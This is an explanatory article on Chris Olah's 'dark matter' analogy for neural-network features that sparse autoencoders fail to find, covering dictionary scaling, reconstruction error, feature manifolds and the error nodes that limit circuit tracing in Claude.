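# Chris Olah's dark matter analogy for what sparse dictionaries miss in neural networks

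## What did Olah mean by the dark matter of neural networks?

In July 2024, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the name "dark matter" for concepts that a neural network may represent but that researchers cannot find inside it, because the concepts appear too rarely in text for present tools to pick them out. He made the comparison in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and he hedges most of what he says there. The collection contains unfinished ideas from the company's interpretability team, which studies what trained networks compute and how they do it. The team asks readers to treat these ideas like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) soon applied the phrase to the part of a network's activity that the tools fail to reconstruct, which need not be the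 same thing.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is the token's activation at that layer. Researchers search activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A feature can be as simple as "this text is in Arabic" or as abstract as "this line of code contains an error".

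The search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. Olah explained the idea with word vectors in a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", because one direction carries gender and another carries royalty. Olah allows that some features may need several dimensions, as long as features add together and scaling a feature changes only its intensity.

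A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, and any language has far more than 500 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network fits more concepts in by using directions that are almost perpendicular, which causes a little interference between them. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The scheme works because features are sparse. Few sentences concern both Japan and Italy, for example, so their directions seldom interfere. In the interview, Olah gives the number of parameters as one upper bound on how many features a network could hold, since weights still have to connect the features to one another.

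Superposition also hides the features, since a single neuron then takes part in many of them and has no single meaning. To undo this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind Olah's note, used a standard design. For an activation $x$, the encoder gives every dictionary entry $i$ a strength

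$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. Most entries come out at zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the entries that remain, together with a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

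$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary did not rebuild. The second term penalizes the use of entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Training does not specify which concepts the entries should represent. Afterward, people (or other language models) inspect the texts on which each entry is active and try to say what it stands for.

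### From coffee shops to a billion features

Olah starts from a dictionary of 13 million features that Anthropic had extracted from Claude, its language model. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude, however, could talk about small coffee shops in the city and answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If the network has a feature for each of them, and if the same ratio holds across everything else that it represents, then the full number of features is at least a hundred times larger:

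$$13{,}000{,}000 \times 100 = 1{,}300{,}000{,}000.$$

Olah does not write out this product. He says only that the example suggests at least two orders of magnitude more features, and probably more, each correspondingly rarer in the data.

Olah's figure of 13 million is almost certainly a count of the working entries in the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. That dictionary had 33,554,432 entries, but roughly 65% were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues put the number of live entries at about 12 million, which is close to Olah's figure.

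Olah also makes the argument about people. Claude knew who Chris Olah was, yet the team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature, and the same must be true of many other moderately well-known people. Olah's other example is "memorization features" that a network may have, each of which would reproduce a particular stretch of text and stay inactive everywhere else. He refers to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the team's earlier study of a one-layer model, which discusses features that work like finite state automata, where one feature raises the probability of the token that activates the next. If networks store a lot of text this way, there could be an extremely large number of these features.

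From these hints, Olah concludes that very rare features may make up the vast majority of a network's features, though each is less important because it so seldom matters. He also concludes that, without a breakthrough, features rarer than some threshold may be impossible in practice to resolve. He compares dictionary learning to a telescope. The first experiments showed only the brightest stars, which are the most common and important features. Better instruments reveal fainter ones, but a large part of the network's universe may stay dark. Olah uses "dark matter" in its older, broader sense of something that observers know only by its influence.

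Olah finds the analogy useful because it brings to mind a science in which some objects of study are out of reach, a situation that interpretability researchers might otherwise not plan for. It also suggests that if nobody can extract the rare features one by one, people might still study them indirectly. In the interview, Olah also worried about what it would mean for safety if a significant fraction of a network stayed inaccessible to the people checking it.

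### How rarity decides what a dictionary finds

The San Francisco example is an anecdote backed by a measurement. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized production model of early 2024, and tested which concepts had a feature in each. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each feature responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation picked out that concept specifically. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough to pass.

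The team ran this on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often nearly always had a feature, while rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across the four groups and fell as the dictionaries grew. For each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries.

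| Nominal size of dictionary | Dead entries | Live entries | Concept frequency that gives an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million | just under 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

How well a dictionary covers rare concepts depends on its number of live entries rather than its nominal size. The largest dictionary was nominally 32 times the size of the smallest, but its reach into rare concepts was only about eleven times greater. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live entries, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They inferred, as a rule of thumb, that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion live entries.

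This rule supports Olah's argument in a second way. If a typical coffee shop comes up a hundred times less often than its neighbourhood, a dictionary just large enough to include the neighbourhoods would need a hundred times as many live entries to include the shops, regardless of how many shops there are per neighbourhood. The result is again about 1.3 billion, but this is the size of the dictionary one would have to train, which is not quite the same as the number of features in Claude.

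Later theoretical work fits the pattern. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already suggested a link with Zipf's law, which says that the nth most frequent item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the first. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) builds a simple model in which features are separate items whose frequencies fall off as a power of their rank. As an SAE grows in this model, it learns features in decreasing order of frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a similar theorem for well-behaved training data, in which a dictionary smaller than the true set of features approximately recovers the most prevalent ones, and enlarging it adds others in decreasing order of prevalence. The theory treats the true number of features as unknown and likely very large.

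The measurement has a confound. The text used for the SAEs closely resembled Claude's own training text, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was also rare for Claude. Perhaps Claude never formed features for the rarest elements, in which case no dictionary would find them. The larger SAEs found rarer concepts in the same model, which is evidence against this as the main explanation. But that evidence only covers concepts down to about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Applying it to the coffee shops is extrapolation, because they are much rarer than that.

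Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, so the model had information that the dictionary was missing.

### Does a coffee shop need a feature of its own?

A network can have information about a thing without having a feature for it, but Olah infers the feature from the information. Templeton and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. A dictionary with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" can specify New York City without a feature for the city itself. Many such combinations are possible, since 13 million features make some 84 trillion pairs. Claude might represent a café by its neighbourhood, its line of business and the words in its name, and look up the remaining facts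 in its weights when a question requires them. The representations of two cafés on one block would still have to differ, but the difference could be as small as a word. A correct answer about a street corner therefore shows that the knowledge is somewhere in the network, but is weak evidence about the form it takes.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give reason to doubt that training the larger dictionary and seeing whether the coffee shops appear would settle the matter. They compared SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old language model, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries pointed in directions unlike anything in the smaller dictionary, and adding these tended to reduce its reconstruction error. They carried information that the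 smaller dictionary had lacked, which is what Olah's picture predicts. Other entries duplicated what was already there, and some of these looked like blends of several of the smaller dictionary's entries.

The blends come from the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries are enough to cover these features, but a blue square then needs two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries can give each combination its own entry, so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the penalty, even though the network has only six features. To look for such blends, the team trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A dictionary of 1.3 billion entries might therefore contain one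 for every café in San Francisco, whether or not Claude represents each café as a single feature. Some of the entries would match features in Claude and others would be blends created by the SAE, and counting the entries would not distinguish the two.

A larger dictionary can both split a feature into finer ones and add features that a smaller dictionary lacks. The million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest of three, had one "San Francisco" feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven finer ones. In the same region of the space, the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

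The factor of one hundred is a separate weakness. It comes from one city that is heavily covered on the web, so Claude probably knows less about the cafés of most other places. Many features also have no rarer versions comparable to individual coffee shops. Templeton and colleagues found features for syntax elements in code and for positions in a list, and it is hard to see what a hundred rarer versions of "third item in a list" would be. Other subjects, such as people, scientific names or memorised text, have a far larger number of rare features than San Francisco does, and a few of these subjects could outweigh all those with few rare features. The ratio could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI's researchers gave a comparable range a month before Olah's note. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), they reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and wrote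 that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take "billions or trillions". They gave no derivation, so this is a second informed guess.

The best-supported part of Olah's argument is that the dictionaries of 2024 were incomplete and that the features they missed were mostly rare. The claim that missing features outnumber known ones by a hundred to one depends on how often networks give a rare thing its own direction, and there is little direct evidence about that.

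### Missing for now or missing for good

The same July 2024 update from Anthropic contains a companion piece by Olah, "The Next Five Hurdles", on what still stands between researchers and a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. The first hurdle is "The Missing Features". Olah writes that superposition would have topped the list a year earlier, but that researchers had since made great progress on it with SAEs. He sees plausible ways to make progress on many of the hurdles and thinks people can work on them in parallel. The dark matter note describes the pessimistic case for the first hurdle, in which researchers never find the missing features.

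Which case applies depends largely on how much computing power the training takes. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that extracting every feature in every layer with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had taken. By their figures, the computing power needed to train an SAE rises with the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, then the amount of training text, and so the number of steps, must rise in proportion to the number of entries. A dictionary a hundred times larger would then take about ten thousand times as much computing power. The supply of text is a lesser problem, because a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens occurs a thousand times in a trillion, and developers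 already train language models on trillions of tokens.

Olah therefore left open what he called a critical question, whether anyone can find a form of dictionary learning that is orders of magnitude more efficient. He thought this did not seem totally impossible but was very uncertain. Templeton and colleagues had two approaches in mind. One was to use less compute per dictionary entry, for example by splitting the dictionary among specialised sub-networks and running only a few at a time. The other was to learn rare features from fewer examples.

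*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) addresses the second. In ordinary training, a rare feature seldom contributes to an update, so the SAE learns it slowly. The paper measures this imbalance with a condition number, roughly the ratio of the fastest learning speed to the slowest. For $K$ features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent $\alpha$, it finds that Adam, the optimiser behind many common SAEs, leaves this number at $K^{\alpha/2}$ or more. With 16,384 features and an exponent of 1, that lower bound is 128. The proposed method, BeFOND, divides out the effect of frequency and brings the ratio down to one under the analysis's simplifying assumptions. The paper tests whether an SAE can recover the rare features using artificial data with 16,384 true features and one dictionary entry for each. For a real model, there is no such list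 of true features to check against, and faster learning does not reduce the number of entries that a billion rare features would need.

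## Is unexplained reconstruction error the same thing as missing features?

Researchers can measure a dictionary's reconstruction error, but they can't count the features it lacks without a list of the language model's true features. The error is an unreliable guide to that number, because a dictionary can lack nearly all of a network's features and still leave almost no error. Some error can also remain when the dictionary has every feature.

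### How the phrase changed its meaning

In July 2024, Olah used "dark matter" for features too rare to find. In October, Engels and colleagues used it for "unexplained variance in activations", which can have causes unrelated to rarity. A month later, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) again used it for rare concepts in *Decoding Dark Matter*, where they tried to recover them with dictionaries for a single subject. In March 2025, two Anthropic papers on tracing a model's computation used it for the mechanisms they could not explain. This meaning is different again, because someone could know every feature in a layer without knowing how the network computes them.

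It has since become common to use "dark matter" to mean unexplained reconstruction error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses dark matter in its chapter on measurement and again, alongside accumulated replacement error, as a failure of current methods.

### A small error can hide a great many features

Suppose that every feature has its own perpendicular direction and always has strength 1 when it is present. The squared length of an activation is then the number of features active on that token. If a dictionary lacks a set $M$ of features and rebuilds the others perfectly, the unexplained share of the average squared length is

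$$\frac{\sum_{i \in M} p_i}{\sum_{i} p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which feature $i$ is active. (Papers usually report a share of the variance, but squared length keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Suppose a network has 100 common features, each active on 10% of tokens, and a million rare ones, each active on one token in 100 million. The common features contribute 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the average squared length, and the rare ones contribute 0.01. A dictionary with only the common features lacks 99.99% of the network's features but leaves 0.1% of the squared length unexplained. If there were a billion rare features, they would contribute 10, and the same dictionary would leave half unexplained.

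A dictionary that has every feature could still leave some variance unexplained. If it rebuilt each feature at 80% of its true strength, the unexplained share would be 0.2² = 4%.

The error therefore limits the number of missing features multiplied by their frequency, and not the number itself. (If strengths vary, the squared strength enters the product too.) Turning an error into a count requires knowing how fast frequencies fall off, and the answer is extremely sensitive to this. Take Olah's rough figures of 13 million features found out of 1.3 billion. If frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the sum of the first $N$ of them is proportional to about $\ln N + 0.58$, and the missing 99% of features account for

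$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1.3 \times 10^9) + 0.58} \approx 21\%$$

of the squared length. If frequencies fall as the rank to the power 1.5 instead, the same missing features account for only about 0.02%.

The reported error also depends on the total variance it is divided by. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the unusually large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions of their activations. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so a dictionary gets most of its score for reconstructing that direction. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the reported error understates the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

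Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. With the same number of active entries, the error outside that direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. So about a third of Qwen's error outside that direction came from how the dictionary was trained, and a dictionary of the same size could avoid it.

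### The error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If missing features were the whole explanation, a large enough dictionary should bring the error down to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, found that their measurements did not point that way. They used a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ strongest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero, so that L0, the average number of active entries, is fixed at $k$. For a dictionary with $n$ entries, the best fit to the error was

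$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. The second term does not depend on $n$. With 32 active entries, it is 0.20. The formula gives a total error of 0.30 for a dictionary of 16 million entries and still about 0.25 for a billion. With 128 active entries, the second term falls only to 0.18.

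Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be a constant, but the fit was substantially worse without one. They guess that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, down to pure noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. When they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations of similar dimension from GPT-2 Small.

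The constant also depends on holding $k$ fixed. If 50 features are present on a token and the dictionary can use only 32 entries, some features will go unrepresented even if the dictionary contains them all. Because the fit covers a limited range of dictionary sizes, it cannot distinguish a true constant from a component that shrinks very slowly, as error from a long tail of rare features might.

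### How much of the error is predictable?

The constant term prompted Engels and colleagues to study the error. They used 329 publicly released SAEs for three open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

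Writing $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for the error, they fitted two linear probes. One predicts the squared length of the error, and the other predicts the whole error vector:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_x \left(a \cdot x - \|e(x)\|^2\right)^2, \qquad B^* = \arg\min_B \sum_x \|Bx - e(x)\|^2.$$

Both probes also include a constant. The probe for squared length accounted for 70–95% of the variation across most layers and SAEs, but was less accurate in the first and last few layers. The probe for the error vector accounted for 15–72% of the variation, with lower values for larger dictionaries. The team calls the predictable part, $B^*x$, linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

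In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, so nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with size, though there were too few released SAEs to be sure. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Extrapolating from the middle layers, Engels and colleagues divided the error into three parts, of which only the first corresponds to missing features: features that a larger dictionary would learn, linear error that would remain at any size, and nonlinear error.

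They then tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that seldom occur together, a linear probe should predict its squared length well. The squared length of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

They also took one dictionary with about 16,000 entries, chosen because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for nonlinear error left 59%. A language model predicted where the new entries would be active from short descriptions of them, and it did about five percentage points better on the entries for linear error. Both differences are modest, and a sparse dictionary could still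 reconstruct 41% of the variance in the supposedly nonlinear part, so that part has substantial structure.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When the team replaced activations with their reconstructions, the predictions got worse, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. The first kept the same dictionary but chose its active entries with gradient pursuit, a slower and more careful search. This cut the total error by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The second used SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total.

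### Why predictability does not settle the cause

Engels and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or some structure that no small set of directions captures. The error then comes from features the dictionary lacks, the dense component, and distortions the SAE introduces when it reconstructs features it does have. If the missing features occupy directions the dictionary covers poorly, a linear map can read them off the activation, so an error that a linear map can predict suggests missing features.

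However, a dictionary that reconstructs every activation at 80% strength also has a perfectly predictable error, since $e(x) = 0.2x$. Engels and colleagues checked for this kind of shrinkage, which would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. They found a value of about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the main cause. But an SAE could shrink some features more than others, and the error would then still be predictable without being parallel to the activation. A dense component confined to its own directions would also be predictable.

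The inference can also fail in the other direction, because missing features can show up as nonlinear error. Suppose the missing features carry a share $s$ of the variance and are spread evenly over the same dimensions as the features the dictionary has. The best linear prediction of the missing part from the activation $x$ is then $sx$. This prediction accounts for only a share $s$ of the missing part and leaves $s(1-s)$ of the total variance as "nonlinear" error, even though that error consists entirely of missing features.

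In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe a test on artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. They left some of the directions out of the reconstruction and added no noise. If the method worked as intended, the linear probe should have explained all the variance. Instead, the unexplained variance rose and then fell in a parabola as they removed more directions.

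They regard random directions as a poor stand-in for real features, and they got better results from a more realistic test that used an SAE's own reconstructions as the artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's distortions correlated 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstructions.

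It is unclear which test better resembles Olah's rare features, because the realistic one only contains features that an SAE has already found. A billion features in a few thousand dimensions would have to overlap heavily, and linear maps are bad at separating overlapping features. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, two sparse features sharing one dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if they are rare enough. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stays flat as the dictionary learns more features. This is the best evidence that it is something other than missing features, because error from missing features should eventually shrink as the dictionary learns them.

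### Curved and dense features

Work since 2024 describes more definitely what a sparse dictionary might fail to rebuild. One possibility is a feature that forms a curve or surface, known as a manifold, instead of a single direction. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and a dictionary has eight evenly spaced entries for it but can use only one at a time. A time halfway between two entries is 22.5 degrees from the nearest, which leaves about 15% of its squared length unexplained. Sixteen entries reduce this to about 4%. The dictionary represents time of day in both cases, and the error arises because it approximates a circle with a small number of directions.

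*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, a measure of the activations' curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error fell with dictionary size. Because curvature changes with depth, the researchers also tested predictions on blocks of layers left out of the fit. Predictions based on geometry were better than those based on depth alone.

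To separate the effect of curvature from that of the number of dimensions, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. The SAEs reconstructed the flat ones essentially perfectly. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left by the largest dictionaries, and the number of dimensions accounted for 23%. For real activations, they could estimate a constant error at only six layers, and at those layers the error was higher where curvature and dimension were higher. They leave open whether this error would persist with an infinitely large dictionary.

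Whether a badly approximated curve counts as a missing feature depends partly on how "feature" is defined. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, next to the dark matter note, Olah describes a multidimensional feature as "something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features". By that description, any finite dictionary lacks infinitely many features of a single circle, which is very different from lacking a feature for a coffee shop.

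The dense component may also be more than noise. SAEs often learn some entries that are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were training flaws. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many come in opposite pairs that together rebuild one direction. When they removed the directions these entries covered and trained again, few new dense entries appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the language model. Some of the entries track position in the text or part of speech. Such features are common, so failing to rebuild one adds a lot of error, but if the number of active entries is fixed, each one takes a place that a rarer feature could have used.

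### Dictionaries for a single subject

Changing a dictionary's training text should recover missing features more easily than changing its size. A concept that is rare on the web may be common in physics papers, so a dictionary trained on those papers has more chances to learn it. Muhamed and colleagues started from a general dictionary of 16,384 entries for a small Gemma model. They used 9,200 tokens of physics text to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a web corpus, then continued training the dictionary on that related text. At the same sparsity, the model predicted physics text better from this dictionary's reconstructions than from those of a dictionary trained further on the whole corpus. The dictionary trained on physics-related text also had entries that promoted more of the rare physics terms.

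They next applied the method to a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses in short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They used SAEs to find and delete the features responsible, then measured accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier handled worst.

| Dictionaries used | After deleting features | After also retraining the classifier |
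|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 entries | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 entries | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 entries | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 entries | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full size, the specialised dictionaries had 908 active features compared with 602, but retraining the classifier removed almost all of their advantage. The reduced dictionaries are a cleaner test because the team knew features were missing from them. Specialised training made up for most of the loss, but a larger general dictionary could already supply the missing features, and making up for those is easier than finding features that no dictionary has found.

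Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training loss that gives the worst-reconstructed examples far more weight than the ordinary average does. In a tiny model, this lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error, which is the usual measure of a dictionary's quality.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, took specialisation further by training SAEs for Gemma 2 entirely on medical text, about 195,000 question-and-answer examples. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than general SAEs of the same size, and a linear probe could predict less of their error. Both results would be expected if the general SAEs had been missing medical features. But part of the gain may arise because nearly all the examples are exam questions in a uniform format, which probably contain fewer features to begin with. Muhamed and colleagues had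 found that repeated training on their small physics sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their medical dictionaries leave a smaller and more purely nonlinear remainder. But they also report a higher nonlinear error than for the general SAEs, measured as a share of the activation's whole variance. Specialisation therefore reduced the linear error by more than the nonlinear error rose. The medical dictionaries seem to have recovered features that the general ones lacked, but they did not reduce the nonlinear error, which Engels and colleagues had found hard to shrink.

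## What does the unexplained part hide when a model's computation is traced?

A dictionary for one layer can show that Claude represents Texas at a certain point in a text, but not what led to that representation or what the model does with it next. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing these steps through a whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Reconstruction error limits tracing more than its size suggests, because a trace stops wherever it reaches that error.

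### From a prompt to a graph

Language models alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector for the token, known as the residual stream. Since a single MLP neuron usually takes part in many features, Ameisen and colleagues put a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP layers. This is a sparse dictionary like an SAE, but it learns to predict what the MLP layers will output from what they read. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

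$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$.

The transcoder is not accurate enough to replace the MLP layers on its own. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLP layers, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. Errors at one layer alter the next layer's input, and they build up across layers.

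For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a "local replacement model". At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the original model's run. The resulting model's output exactly matches the original's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input. The corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder has captured the computation.

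With attention fixed, features affect one another linearly. A feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of a later feature $t$, and these contributions add up to $t$'s whole input. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow, and the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the corrections, which the team calls error nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They typically remove nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Then they group similar features by hand and test the result on the original model.

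Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Why a trace stops at an error node

The graph shows how strongly an error node affects later features, but the node has no label and no incoming arrows. The real MLP layer computed the missing part of its output from earlier activations, so the graph omits the error's causes. If the dictionary had no Texas features, for example, part of the push toward "Austin" would come from error nodes, and the path back to "Dallas" would be missing.

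Both papers list "Reconstruction Errors & Dark Matter" among their limitations. Lindsey and colleagues write that they explain only a fraction of the model's computation. Error nodes are a particular problem on prompts that need many steps of reasoning and on unusual prompts, which the transcoder reconstructs less accurately. The team chose simple prompts to avoid this, but error nodes still contributed significantly to the published graphs.

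Ameisen and colleagues blame the problem partly on dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model represents, which is Olah's original sense of dark matter. In their worst example, a harmful request written in scrambled text, error nodes made up almost all of the graph over the scrambled words, and they could not trace what led the model to refuse. They also note that people's descriptions of features are usually much coarser than the features themselves, an inaccuracy that error nodes don't capture.

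The methods paper proposes five remedies:

- Train larger transcoders on more data.
- Change the architecture so that it can express more.
- Fine-tune the transcoder on the kind of text under study.
- Train the replacement model more end to end, instead of only on squared error, so that the remaining errors have less influence even if they are no smaller.
- Find a way to trace back through error nodes.

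The SAE results suggest that the first would help only up to a point, since part of the error hardly shrank as dictionaries grew. The third resembles the single-subject dictionaries, which recovered some missing features. The fifth would leave a node in the path that nobody can interpret, but researchers could at least see what fed into it.

### Small gaps on long paths

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. On average, 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an average of 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

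These percentages don't measure how much of a computation anyone can follow. If each node gets 80% of its input from features or prompt tokens and the rest from error nodes, then 64% of the influence (0.8²) is still traceable two steps back from the output, and only 33% five steps back.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation their graph explains. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the chance that a random walk backward from the output reaches a token of the prompt before it reaches an error node. At each node, the walk picks one input at random, with stronger inputs more likely.

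For one example graph, the paper gives the cross-layer transcoder a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, each confined to a single layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. The two methods do almost equally well at a single step, but per-layer transcoders need more steps because they often repeat a feature from layer to layer. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. Part of that agreement must be luck, because the lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

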